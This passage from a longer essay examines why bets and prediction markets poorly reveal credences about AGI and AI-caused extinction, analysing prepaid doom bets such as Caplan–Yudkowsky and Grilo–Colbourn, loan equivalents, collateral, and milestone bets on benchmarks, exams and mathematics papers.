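Asking for a price is only one way to elicit a probability from someone. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999), which reprints a 1988 analysis by Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler, compares three procedures.

The promissory note is the ticket from the earlier examples. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014) describes how experimenters use it. The subject names the highest price she is willing to pay, the experimenter draws a price at random, and she gets the ticket only if the random price is lower than hers, so she gains nothing by naming a false price. With a scoring rule, the experimenter instead pays her according to a formula that compares her stated probability with the outcome.

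In the lottery procedure, she chooses between a prize if AGI arrives and a chance q of winning the same prize in a draw from an urn. The experimenter varies q until she is indifferent. The prize is the same in both options, but its value doesn't cancel out because it depends on whether AGI arrives. The AGI ticket pays only if AGI arrives, when a dollar is worth m, so the ticket is worth pm per dollar of prize. The urn can pay whether or not AGI arrives, so it is worth q(pm + 1 − p). She is indifferent when q = pm/(pm + 1 − p), so the lottery gives the same distorted figure as the ticket.

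Kadane and Winkler found that the lottery, the note and the scoring rule all recover the expert's probability if an extra dollar is worth the same to her however much money she has. If the dollar's value to her depends on her wealth, the lottery still works, provided that she has no other stake in the event. The note and the scoring rule need that condition too, and because of risk aversion they also need payments close to zero. If she does have another stake, all three can give the wrong probability.

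The analysis gives especially extreme results for a market at equilibrium. Suppose the woman with the AI shares can freely buy and sell tickets on AGI at 20 cents. If a ticket is worth more than that to her, she buys, and each purchase gives her more money in the future where AGI arrives, which makes another dollar there less useful to her. She stops when the next ticket is worth exactly 20 cents to her. Anyone who then offers her a small bet will learn only the market price, whatever her credence is.

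Hardly anyone can meet the no-stakes condition for a question about AGI, though many experts could meet it for a question about rainfall in another country. The people who know most about AI often own shares in AI companies.

### Remedies and what they assume

Economists have proposed several ways to recover the credence, and each of them replaces the assumption that m is 1 with another.

Some methods rely on very large prizes. Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*, designed one such experiment, and Jaffray and Karni (1999), in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable*, designed another for people whose other holdings are hidden. Both assume that there is a limit to how much good money can do anyone. As the prizes grow, a person's choices get closer to revealing her credence. The experimenter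 must either pay out very large sums or ask about imaginary prizes, which leave the subject with nothing at stake. The method cannot work for a question about extinction, because nobody would be alive to use the prize.

Jaffray and Karni also propose inferring a person's hidden holdings from her other choices before eliciting her credence. This could help with the woman who owns AI shares. But the method assumes that AGI matters to her only through money, so it cannot correct for her fear of dying or for the possibility that money becomes useless.

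Karni and David Schmeidler suggested measuring m with hypothetical questions. An interviewer might ask a forecaster to imagine that a fair coin decides whether AGI arrives, and then ask whether she would rather have an extra $100 if it does not or an extra $1,000 if it does. Because the coin replaces her own credence with a probability of 50%, indifference would mean that her m is 0.1. Combined with a ticket price of 13 cents, that gives a credence of 60%. The method assumes that her imagined preferences match the ones she acts on. Baccelli thinks any complete solution has to go beyond choices in some way like this, but admits that the practical meaning of these preferences is doubtful. The method is also a weak safeguard against insincerity, because an insincere forecaster could choose answers about m that make his bets fit whatever he has said in public.

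Jacques Drèze's 1961 approach applies to people who can influence the event. What they will do or give up to make it more likely is evidence of both their beliefs and their preferences. This might work for the head of an AI company but not for a commentator who can't affect when AGI arrives. More recently, Jay Lu showed that one can recover a person's credences from how her choices shift as she receives different information, though this takes a great many choices.

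In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) proposes replacing bets on the event with bets on something related to it that the bettor does not care about. His examples concern the paralysed husband, but the method also applies to AGI.

Suppose an experimenter shows a forecaster a report that predicts AGI by 2030, and truthfully tells him that its author is equally likely to be a well-informed insider or someone who was guessing. He then makes two bets on which it was, one that counts only if AGI arrives by 2030 and one that counts only if it does not. Within each bet, he wins or loses in the same kind of world, so m cancels out.

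Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the author was an insider, and he will pay 60 cents for it in the bet that counts if AGI arrives and 20 cents in the bet that counts if it doesn't. Let p be his credence in AGI if the author was guessing, which is the same as his credence without the report, and let r be his credence if the author was an insider. By Bayes' rule, r/p must equal 60/40 and (1 − r)/(1 − p) must equal 20/80, so r = 90% and p = 60%. The experimenter learns his credence without knowing anything about m.

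The method requires the forecaster to trust the 50% figure, think the insider's report is informative, update his beliefs correctly, and not care who wrote the report once he knows whether AGI has arrived. These assumptions are much easier to defend than the assumption that m is 1. But few people would enjoy making such a bet, and a public challenge based on one would confuse most audiences. The method also fails when m is zero, because the forecaster then has no reason to think about a bet that counts only if AGI arrives.

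A person may refuse to pay for a ticket on an event because she thinks the event impossible or because money would mean nothing to her if it happened. Her hypothetical preferences, unlike the refusal itself, can show which reason applies. But Baccelli shows that if money would mean nothing to her, even those preferences cannot reveal her credence in the event.

### Markets on human extinction

Prediction markets sell shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A "yes" share on human extinction by 2030 can never pay its holder, because it is worthless if people survive, and if they don't, nobody is left to pay or collect the dollar.

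Someone who thinks human extinction is impossible will sell a share that pays out if humanity goes extinct for 5 cents, and expect to keep the money. Someone who is 90% sure of extinction should be just as willing to sell, because she also keeps the 5 cents in every future where she is alive to spend it. Both want to sell, so the price can't measure how many people hold each view.

A trader might still buy at 5 cents, hoping to sell at 8 after alarming news. He is then predicting the mood of other traders, and whoever holds the share at the deadline loses what they paid for it. If everyone foresees this, nobody will buy on the last day, so nobody will buy the day before to resell, and so on back to the day the market opened. Real prices may still stay above zero, because some people buy for fun or to make a point, and because sellers have to lock up money for years to earn a few cents.

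Suppose someone expects a disaster that would kill nine in ten people and make an extra dollar worth five times as much to the survivors. If the exchange could still pay, her m before the disaster would be 0.1 × 5, or 0.5. A share on that event would trade too low, but its price would still respond to people's beliefs. If the disaster would kill everyone, a believer can gain from a bet only if the doubter pays in advance.

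### The feast-or-famine bet

Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a bet that covers outcomes in which money would probably still be worth something. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky suspects AI will change the world economy dramatically but hasn't decided whether the change will be good or bad. Caplan expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity and the internet did.

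Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, inflation-adjusted world output is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. The loser pays the amount adjusted for consumer price inflation. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period.

Karnofsky is risking $1,000 to win $5,000, so the implied probability is 1,000/6,000, or 16.7%. If m were 1, the bet would show that his credence in feast or famine is above 16.7% and Caplan's is below it.

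Winning $5,000 would be worth less to Karnofsky in a richer world and more in a poorer one. To estimate the difference, suppose that ordinary growth would double world output by 2044 (about 3.5% a year), that his income would rise and fall with world output, and that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. The table shows what his winnings would then be worth to him in the dollars of an ordinary 2044. The last column gives the credence at which he would break even if he thought he could win only through that outcome.

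| Outcome | m | Value of $5,000 to Karnofsky | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output halves | 4 | $20,000 | 5% |
| Output quadruples, but AI systems keep the extra | 1 | $5,000 | 17% |
| Output quadruples and people share in it | 0.5 | $2,500 | 29% |
| Output grows twentyfold and people share in it | 0.1 | $500 | 67% |

The bet also counts output that AI systems keep for themselves. Caplan, who judges the bet, has promised to include output that official statistics might miss, such as things autonomous AIs build in outer space that no human buys or uses. Karnofsky could therefore win without being any richer than he would have been otherwise.

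Because he is undecided between abundance and collapse, his m should be an average. If he thinks halving and quadrupling equally likely, and expects people to share in any growth, his m is 2.25 and he should accept with any credence above 8%. His acceptance is then weaker evidence of a dramatic forecast than it would be if the threshold were 16.7%. Caplan, however, would accept under those assumptions only if his credence were below 8%, since he might have to find $5,000 during an economic collapse. The stakes are so small that either man may have ignored all of this.

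If either man dies or becomes incapacitated before the bet is resolved, the financial stakes are void, though one of them will still be the official winner. The money therefore depends only on futures in which both men survive until then, so Karnofsky would have no reason to ask for different odds if he came to think it much more likely that AI would kill everyone before 2044.

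## Prepaid bets on human extinction by AI

Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, but someone who expects it can take the money beforehand. In a prepaid bet, the person who doubts the catastrophe pays at once, and the other repays a larger sum if it has not happened by an agreed date. The economist Garett Jones (Econlib, 2012) called this an "uninsurance policy", because the seller collects a premium and pays out only if things turn out fine. One reader pointed to an earlier version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will destroy humanity, and another suspected that the idea was economists' folklore.

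In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) calls the two sides the optimist and the pessimist. The optimist pays the pessimist up front, so the pessimist can spend the money before the world's predicted end. If the world survives, the pessimist repays the optimist with a premium.

### The three bets

In January 2017 Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky or his heirs must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless an AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under Caplan's published terms, the world has not ended if biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world. He would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he could never collect if the world ended.

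Yudkowsky wrote that the idea behind the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part". In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump's election, while Caplan had won all of his bets. Yudkowsky therefore proposed, half in jest, to use Caplan's winning streak by having him bet on humanity's survival.

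The next bet was about a hundred times larger. Vasco Grilo had given 78% of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but he had come to think animal welfare was a better cause. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes how he approached Greg Colbourn, who thought AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year. He paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of his choice in January 2028.

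In 2026 Colbourn also bet with Caplan on the same terms as Yudkowsky, but with a larger stake and much less time until the deadline. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn owes $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030.

### The interest rate hidden in the odds

The money doubles in all three bets, so they differ financially mainly in how long that takes. Doubling over 13 years requires annual growth of 2^(1/13) − 1, or 5.5% above inflation. Grilo counted 3.67 years between his payment and Colbourn's, which requires annual growth of 21%. Caplan's 2026 bet runs for a little less than four years, so its rate is also about 21%.

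The last two rows of this table assume that either side could otherwise earn 5% a year above inflation, which Grilo gives as the average return on global shares from 1900 to 2022. The last row also assumes that the pessimist is certain to pay if he survives.

| | Caplan and Yudkowsky | Grilo and Colbourn | Caplan and Colbourn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist pays now | $100 | €10,000 | $250 |
| Pessimist repays, plus inflation | $200 | €20,000 | $500 |
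| Length | 13 years | 3.67 years | under 4 years |
| Real annual interest | 5.5% | 21% | about 21% |
| Chance of repayment at which the optimist breaks even | 94% | 60% | about 60% |
| Yearly risk of doom at which the pessimist breaks even | 0.45% | 13% | about 13% |

At 5% a year, Caplan's $100 would have grown to $189 by 2030, so he needs at least a 94% chance of receiving the $200 to come out ahead. Grilo's €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000, so he needs only a 60% chance of receiving €20,000.

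If Caplan was sure that Yudkowsky would pay, Caplan's acceptance of the bet in 2017 suggests that he put the chance of doom by 2030 below 6%. With the same confidence in payment, the two later bets suggest only that the optimist's estimate was below 40%. Grilo estimated the extinction risk over the length of his bet at less than one in two million, but someone whose estimate was about a million times higher could have accepted the same terms.

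Even those ceilings depend on what the optimist would otherwise have done with the money. Suppose Caplan would have left his $100 in a fund until 2030. If the world ends first, he loses the money either way, so the chance of doom should not affect his choice. His choice should depend only on whether Yudkowsky will pay if everyone survives. An investor who thought Yudkowsky was 95% likely to pay in that case would do better with the bet, even if he also thought there was a 90% chance of doom. His credence in doom matters only if he gives up something he would have enjoyed before the deadline. Someone that worried probably would have spent the money early, but an observer could not tell this from his willingness to bet.

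Caplan understood that he was lending money, and described the 2017 bet as "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%", since at that rate he could have doubled his money without Yudkowsky. He considers the 2026 bet a much better deal for himself because the money doubles much faster, and says pessimists should like it better too, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected. But they would have to be far more pessimistic to break even. Yudkowsky needed a yearly extinction risk of only half a percent, while Colbourn needs 13%, or 40% over 3.67 years.

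### Borrowing and spending savings

Colbourn's bet implies that his credence in doom was above 40% only if he had no cheaper way to get the money. When Caplan announced the 2017 bet, the economist Scott Sumner said that he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage if the world ended either, and asked how the bet differed from any other loan. Sumner thought it made sense as a way for two prominent people to put their predictions on record, but that without the public debate it was "really just a loan".

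iter.ca's essay *Loans are bets on doom* gives the example of a pessimist who receives $100 now and owes $200 in ten years. This is a loan at 7.18% a year with all the interest due at the end. Some lenders offer a similar product, called a balloon loan, so a pessimist who owns land might take out a balloon mortgage instead.

Zach Stein-Perlman made the same objection to Colbourn in the comments under Grilo's post. Even at a high interest rate, Colbourn could have borrowed 10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about 15,000 four years later. He could also have donated from his savings, which would have cost him the growth on that money.

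The next table shows what each option would cost Colbourn on average for €10,000 over the 3.67 years to January 2028, at different credences in doom before then. Costs are in 2024 euros, and the interest rates are all above inflation.

| Source of the €10,000 | Cost if the world survives | Average cost at 10% doom | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings that would have earned 5% | €12,000 | €10,800 | €6,000 | €1,200 |
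| Loan at 10% | €14,200 | €12,800 | €7,100 | €1,400 |
| Loan at 15% | €16,700 | €15,000 | €8,400 | €1,700 |
| Prepaid bet | €20,000 | €18,000 | €10,000 | €2,000 |

None of the options in the table costs Colbourn anything if doom occurs, so a higher credence in doom lowers their expected costs in the same proportion. The bet stays at the bottom of the table whether he thinks doom is 10% or 90% likely. An observer therefore can't infer his credence from his choice of the bet, and someone who refused it and took a bank loan instead might be more pessimistic than he is.

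This also weakens the evidence from Yudkowsky's bet, though less so, because 5.5% above inflation is not an unusual interest rate for a loan. One reader of Caplan's announcement objected to the size of the stake, which was trivial compared with what either man would earn over the 13 years.

In reply to Stein-Perlman's argument, Grilo said that a pessimist need not choose between a loan and a bet. The pessimist should borrow from banks until further loans become as expensive as the bet, and then use both. This is correct, and it shows when a prepaid bet would be informative. Someone who has used up his savings and cheaper credit and still wants money at 21% must badly want to spend before the deadline. He may expect the world to end, but he may also have an urgent medical bill.

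### Colbourn's reasons for accepting

Colbourn answered the charge that he had made a bad bet by saying that he could not get a bank loan because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency through Aave, an automated lending system, at around 10% a year, but the rate might rise above 15% and he might lose his collateral. A fall in the cryptocurrency's price could also force him to sell at a bad moment. These risks do make the loan less attractive, and an unsecured lender might well have charged someone without a regular income 21%. But Colbourn had substantial assets. He offered to bet as much as $250,000 and said that he could sell a rental house to pay if he lost.

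He was reluctant to sell his investments because he expected them to more than double before he had to repay Grilo. He thought one successful start-up in ten would be enough, as would a doubling in the price of his cryptocurrency. If he was right and the world survived, selling €10,000 of his investments would have cost him more than €20,000, which was more than the bet would cost him. That is a sensible reason to accept the bet, but it would appeal equally to an investor who thought extinction impossible. Another commenter had already warned that such bets could turn out to be about returns on capital instead of doom.

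Colbourn also argued that money was worth far more to PauseAI now than twice as much would be in 2028, and that he would be delighted to have to repay the donation if it helped prevent a catastrophe. This argument explains why he wanted the money early, but not why he wanted it from Grilo, since PauseAI could have spent borrowed money just as quickly. It suggests that he took the danger seriously, because someone who dismissed it would not pay to support a campaign against it. But a donor who put the chance of doom at 5% might find the campaign just as urgent.

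He said his main motive was signalling. He wanted to back his views with money and challenge people who were sure that AI posed no danger in the near term to do the same. He would have preferred an opponent hostile to his concerns. He thought a smaller stake would have attracted less attention, especially as Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made a small bet.

A bet can be evidence of sincere belief even when it is an expensive way to raise money. Compared with giving from savings that earn 5%, the bet costs Colbourn an extra €8,000 if the world survives. With a 50% credence in doom, he expects to pay €4,000 extra, while a posturer who thought doom impossible would expect to pay the full €8,000. If the attention is worth between €4,000 and €8,000 to each of them, only the sincere believer gains by betting, as with the charitable stakes considered earlier. Colbourn probably valued the attention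 at more than €8,000, since he said it would be a win if even one more person came to take near-term doom as seriously as he did.

One commenter thought it slightly bad for people to present a losing bet as a test of beliefs when they hope to recover the loss in publicity for their cause. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose, because he gave himself a 50% chance of never having to repay. By the simplest calculation, he breaks even at those odds, since he receives €10,000 now and has a 50% chance of repaying €20,000 later. Grilo noted that Colbourn's median date for extinction was slightly after January 2028, so by the same calculation Colbourn expected to lose a little. Colbourn would have preferred a five-year bet but agreed to the earlier date to get the bet made. An observer who believes his statements about his odds and motives learns more from them than from the terms of the bet.

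### Getting repaid

The optimist's other worry is that the pessimist will survive and not pay. Jones thought trust would be the main obstacle to an uninsurance policy. He suggested that, in return for $1 now, the pessimist could promise $2 in twelve years with collateral, or perhaps $4 without it. If a lender values the two offers equally, and the collateral makes the $2 certain, the lender must think an unsecured pessimist has a 50% chance of paying. The extra interest then reflects the borrower's perceived reliability, not beliefs about the apocalypse.

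A sincere pessimist may be an especially bad credit risk because he expects to have no use for money after the deadline and so has little reason to save any. One of Caplan's readers suggested that Yudkowsky's credit risk might depend on how devoted he was to his view of AI, and another thought the most important question was whether anyone would remember to settle the bet in 2030. A commenter under Grilo's post argued that a person who was almost sure of doom could rationally spend everything and worry about his reputation only if he survived. If the money might help to avert the disaster, he could even believe he had a duty to spend it.

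Colbourn rejected this reasoning. He wrote that only an "immoral sociopath" would be indifferent to the disgrace of not paying, and he blamed the dangerous state of AI on people who exploit what everyone shares for short-term gain. Colbourn's altruistic motives and the private information he had given Grilo reassured Grilo, who expected to receive 90% of the repayment. Since Grilo thought extinction almost impossible, practically all of the missing 10% must reflect doubts about payment.

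Colbourn considered several kinds of security and found a problem with each:

- He could pledge his public reputation, which he said he valued above the sums involved, but he did not expect strangers to take his word for it.
- A contract could name his house as collateral, but he had heard from someone who consulted a lawyer that a court probably would not enforce it.
- A third party could hold the money in escrow, but both sides would have to trust the third party, and the money would be tied up.
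- A program on a blockchain could hold cryptocurrency and pay the winner automatically, but he would have to deposit far more than he owed in case the price fell.

Yudkowsky objected to arrangements that lock up the repayment. Suppose Colbourn has €20,000 in cash and puts all of it in escrow to guarantee his debt to Grilo. PauseAI gets €10,000 from Grilo, but Colbourn can't spend the escrowed money, and it goes to Grilo if the world survives. If Colbourn had instead given PauseAI €10,000 himself, the campaign would have received the same amount and he would still have €10,000 to spend. With cash in escrow, the bet is therefore worse for him whether or not the world ends.

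Colbourn answered that he would get back any deposit beyond what he owed, and that he planned to keep about half of his wealth for the long term anyway, since he saw a 50% chance of surviving the next five years. Locking up money he did not intend to spend would be little hardship, but the bet would be better than a direct donation only if the locked assets kept growing for his benefit and more than doubled.

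A house is better security than cash because the owner can live in it or rent it out while it secures the debt. One of Jones's readers made this point about mortgages, which let a pessimist keep both the house and the borrowed money until the extinction they expect. A prepaid bet secured on property could therefore suit a pessimist who owns a house but can't meet a bank's income requirements, though it would still need a legally enforceable contract.

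In March 2025 a forum user published *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025). The template is a deed, or formal written promise, worded as a gift to avoid the difficulties of enforcing a wager. bruce had donated $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch, which Colbourn chose. Separately, Colbourn promised to give bruce or a charity of bruce's choice $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. He owes each payment only if more than a billion biological humans are alive when it falls due. bruce warned that he was not a lawyer and that the template was not guaranteed to avoid the enforcement difficulties.

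Colbourn repays one and a half times the donation, compared with twice in his bet with Grilo, but he repays part of it much sooner, so the real interest rate is still about 20% a year. The donor matches a 5% return if each payment is about 74% likely to arrive. Splitting the repayment also gives the donor some warning, since a missed first instalment would raise doubts about the second. One reader who wanted to make the same arrangement preferred to call it a "donation trade".

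### Soon and lethal together

A prepaid bet on extinction would not isolate anyone's AGI timeline, even if repayment were fully secured and neither bettor could borrow elsewhere. The pessimist wins only if AGI arrives and kills everyone before the deadline. His credence in winning is therefore his probability that AGI arrives by then, multiplied by his probability that, if it does, it also kills everyone by then.

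Suppose one person thinks AGI has a 45% chance of arriving before 2030 and, if it does, a 90% chance of killing everyone by then. Another puts these chances at 90% and 45%. Both put the chance of extinction by 2030 at about 40%, roughly the break-even point in Caplan's 2026 bet, despite their very different timelines. A third person is 95% sure that AGI will arrive by 2030 but thinks it has only a 2% chance of killing everyone by then. She should be as willing to take Caplan's side as someone who thinks AGI is a century away.

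The catastrophe itself would also take time. When Colbourn told Grilo that AGI was zero to five years away, he might have meant that it was equally likely to arrive at any point in that period. If so, there was a 73% chance of AGI within the 3.67 years of the bet, and a 90% chance of doom after AGI would make doom 66% likely. Colbourn's figure of around 50% by the deadline may be lower because it allows for a delay between AGI and the deaths.

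Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, gave a 10% chance of AGI in 2026, based on an aggregation of forecasts, and argued that governments should plan around that date instead of the median. Combined with a 90% chance of doom, this implies a risk of about 9% from AGI built in 2026. That is below the 13% a year at which he breaks even with Caplan, but he may expect the risk to rise sharply before 2030. He also wrote that humanity would probably cross a point of no return soon after AGI, even if extinction took a couple of years. If AGI arrived in 2029 and killed everyone in 2031, Colbourn would owe Caplan $500 despite having been right about the danger.

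For the same reason, a payment to Caplan in 2030 would not show that people with short timelines were wrong, because he would also win if AGI arrived in 2028 and cured diseases.

Another bet comes closer to testing whether AGI would be lethal, regardless of when it arrives. A reader of Caplan's 2017 announcement wrote that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. Yudkowsky owes him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that is not aligned with human values and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance of both happening is 1%. He could accept these terms because he thinks such an AI would almost certainly destroy the world, but someone who thinks nobody will ever build one could accept them too.

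## Bets on milestones that come before AGI

A believer in short timelines can also bet on something that should happen before AGI or at the same time, such as a test score, a mathematical result or a rise in unemployment. If AI passes the test in 2026 and the loser pays that year, the winner can spend the money in a fairly ordinary world. The relative value of money then stays close to 1, so an observer can again infer the bettor's credence from the odds.

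That credence concerns the milestone, however. Getting from there to an AGI timeline takes a second belief, which bettors rarely state. Let p be the chance a person gives to AGI by the deadline, a the chance of the milestone if AGI arrives by then, and b the chance of the milestone if it does not. Her credence in the milestone is

pa + (1 − p)b

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance, and thinks the milestone is 95% likely if AGI comes and 60% likely if it does not. Another gives AGI a 5% chance, and thinks the milestone is 95% likely if AGI comes and 73% likely if it does not. Both give the milestone about a 74% chance overall, so they would accept the same bets on it, although the first thinks AGI is eight times as likely as the second does.

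A bet on a milestone that rarely happens without AGI would distinguish between these two people. But AGI would probably have arrived by the time the loser had to pay, so the money might again be worthless. People turned to milestone bets to avoid this problem, but the bets avoid it less the more they reveal about AGI.

Four bets made between 2022 and 2025 show how this works with real money. The first had two versions with different deadlines.

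| Milestone | Staked on it | Staked against it | Implied probability | Outcome or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of seven AI achievements by 2026 | $500 | $500 | 50% | Conceded in 2023 |
| At least two of the seven by 2030 | $1,500 | $500 | 75% | Conceded in 2023 |
| AI gets As on an economist's exams | $500 | $500 | 50% | January 2029 |
| AI writes top-level mathematics papers | $250 | $750 | 25% | Conceded in August 2026 |
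| US unemployment averages above 8% in 2027 | $1,000 | $2,000 | 33% | January 2028 |

### Seven achievements

In April 2022 a writer on the forum LessWrong gave a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. The writer urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, to raise the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 against this view. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, both AI researchers, would win if no more than one of these seven things happened by the deadline:

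- AI scores above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects
- a company spends more than 10^30 operations, or $1 billion of computing at cloud prices, on training one model
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS at the first attempt
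- AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a robot washes dishes with an ordinary dishwasher and stacks them in a cabinet, reliably and at close to human speed
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

Tomás B. took the 2026 version at even odds, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 version at three to one. Helm-Burger said he wanted to convince people that he took his beliefs seriously. He added that he was betting on frightening progress towards a runaway AI, not on the runaway itself.

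Reaching two of the seven milestones is more likely than it may seem. If the milestones were independent, a 23% chance of each would give about a 50% chance of reaching at least two, and a 34% chance of each would give about a 75% chance. In reality, their chances tend to rise together as AI improves, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Barnett put his chance of losing the 2030 bet above 50%. He took it because the odds were good, since he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. Some readers concluded that he must have short timelines. He denied this, saying that he saw a huge gap between AI doing well on benchmarks and AI having a large effect on the economy. In the formula, his b was high. An observer who knew only that he had bet against AI progress would have misjudged what he expected to happen, and his forecast for the milestones might have misled others about his AGI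 timeline.

One reader pointed out that someone could believe in short timelines, give dangerous AI a 30% chance, and still reasonably decline a bet that requires a much higher credence. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so such a person should think them much more likely than 30%. Both points are fair. Suppose AGI were certain to bring at least two of the milestones. By the formula, someone with a 30% credence in AGI by 2030 would also need to see at least a 64% chance of reaching two milestones without AGI for the three-to-one odds to be worth taking.

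Not everyone agreed that the milestones would come before AGI. The person who wrote the original warning could imagine an AI that was superb at software engineering but still bad at driving, because driving and handling objects require a detailed model of the physical world. Another reader objected that the winner of the 2030 version would have money tied up for almost eight years to gain 33%, or about 3.8% a year, and that the money might be worthless by then. Barnett and Besiroglu had offered a series of two-year contracts to reduce the problem of the long wait.

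Their position weakened within months, when Google's Minerva model solved over half of the MATH problems in June 2022. Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, exactly the break-even point for each bet. He then looked through the problems and found that many needed only routine calculation. The previous record of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, a small model by the standards of 2022. He concluded that the test was easier than he had thought, and moved his median date for AGI only a few years earlier.

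Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu followed in December. No milestone had clearly been met when Barnett conceded. GPT-4 had averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required more than 80% in every subject. Both men paid, and one of the winners reserved the right to return the money if the losers unexpectedly turned out to be right.

About three years after the offer, AI had passed the four tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics, but had not met the dishwashing robot or Tesla targets. Barnett had written in his retrospective that he still thought he was right about the robot. He thought the bet was bad even for someone with medium or long timelines, because existing trends already pointed to a loss.

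When readers asked about his own timeline, he said his median had moved from about 2030 to 2025 if AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant radically transforming the human condition. The second median was still that late because he saw many possible causes of delay, such as regulation or war. He thought the single most likely date for such a transformation was in the mid-2030s.

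### An economist's midterms

By then Barnett was on the other side of a bet about AI progress. ChatGPT had scored 31 out of 100, a D, on Bryan Caplan's labour economics midterm. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan compared enthusiasm for AI to mass hysteria and estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise. Barnett bet him $500 at even odds that by 30 January 2029 an AI would get an A or A- on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms. Barnett chooses the AI, and Caplan must give it one attempt at each exam.

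Barnett, who expected rapid progress, paid his $500 in January 2023, whereas in prepaid bets on extinction the doubter pays first. At 5% a year, his $500 would have grown to $670 in six years. He therefore needed about a 67% chance of winning to break even, since a win would return $1,000, his deposit plus Caplan's stake. He also took the risk that AGI would make the $1,000 useless before he collected it. That risk was small if he expected AI to meet the bet's exam target long before AGI arrived.

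GPT-4 took the same midterm that March, when an A required a score of 60. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett gave it 66 and noted that Caplan had won 24 bets in a row before this one. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class.

Caplan first suspected that his blog post about an earlier exam had ended up in GPT-4's training data, though knowledgeable friends assured him that it had not. He then gave GPT-4 an exam for a course he had never taught before. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that GPT-4 got the highest score.

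Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in 2026 and an equal mix of As and Bs by 2029. If the AI had a 50% chance of an A on each of six exams, it would get at least five As only 11% of the time. So when Caplan made the bet, he probably thought he had nearly a 90% chance of winning. After seeing GPT-4's answers, he put his chance of winning at 10–15%, and attributed even that to luck.

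He admitted that his base rates had been a poor guide but did not concede the bet, adding that inflation was reducing the value of what he would have to repay. This was consistent with his stated credence, since conceding would have given up a 10–15% chance of winning. The terms give him until January 2029 to run the full test. In early 2025, traders in the Manifold prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by* gave him a 7% chance.

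The exam bet is weak evidence about AGI, whoever wins. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that what AI systems do in school overlaps very little with the skills they need in a job. Another thought AI would be extremely useful but was unsure about taking Barnett's side, because few companies had a reason to build an AI to pass economics exams.

### Papers worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics*

In March 2025 Besiroglu, who had lost the 2022 bet by underestimating AI, bet Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, that AI would progress quickly. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750 that by 2030 AI would write papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals.

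*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives more detailed terms. The papers had to be in number theory, and the AI had to do the research without detailed guidance and with no more than $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt himself was the judge. He interpreted the terms as requiring a repeatable ability, but said a single feat such as proving the Riemann hypothesis should also be enough. He intended to favour Besiroglu in unclear cases.

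Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. A month later, he and Erdil, his co-founder at Mechanize, gave dates of 2045 or later for full automation. The bet is compatible with those dates if AI can do first-rate mathematics long before it can do every job. Someone who saw only Besiroglu's 2022 and 2025 bets would think his timelines had gone from long to short.

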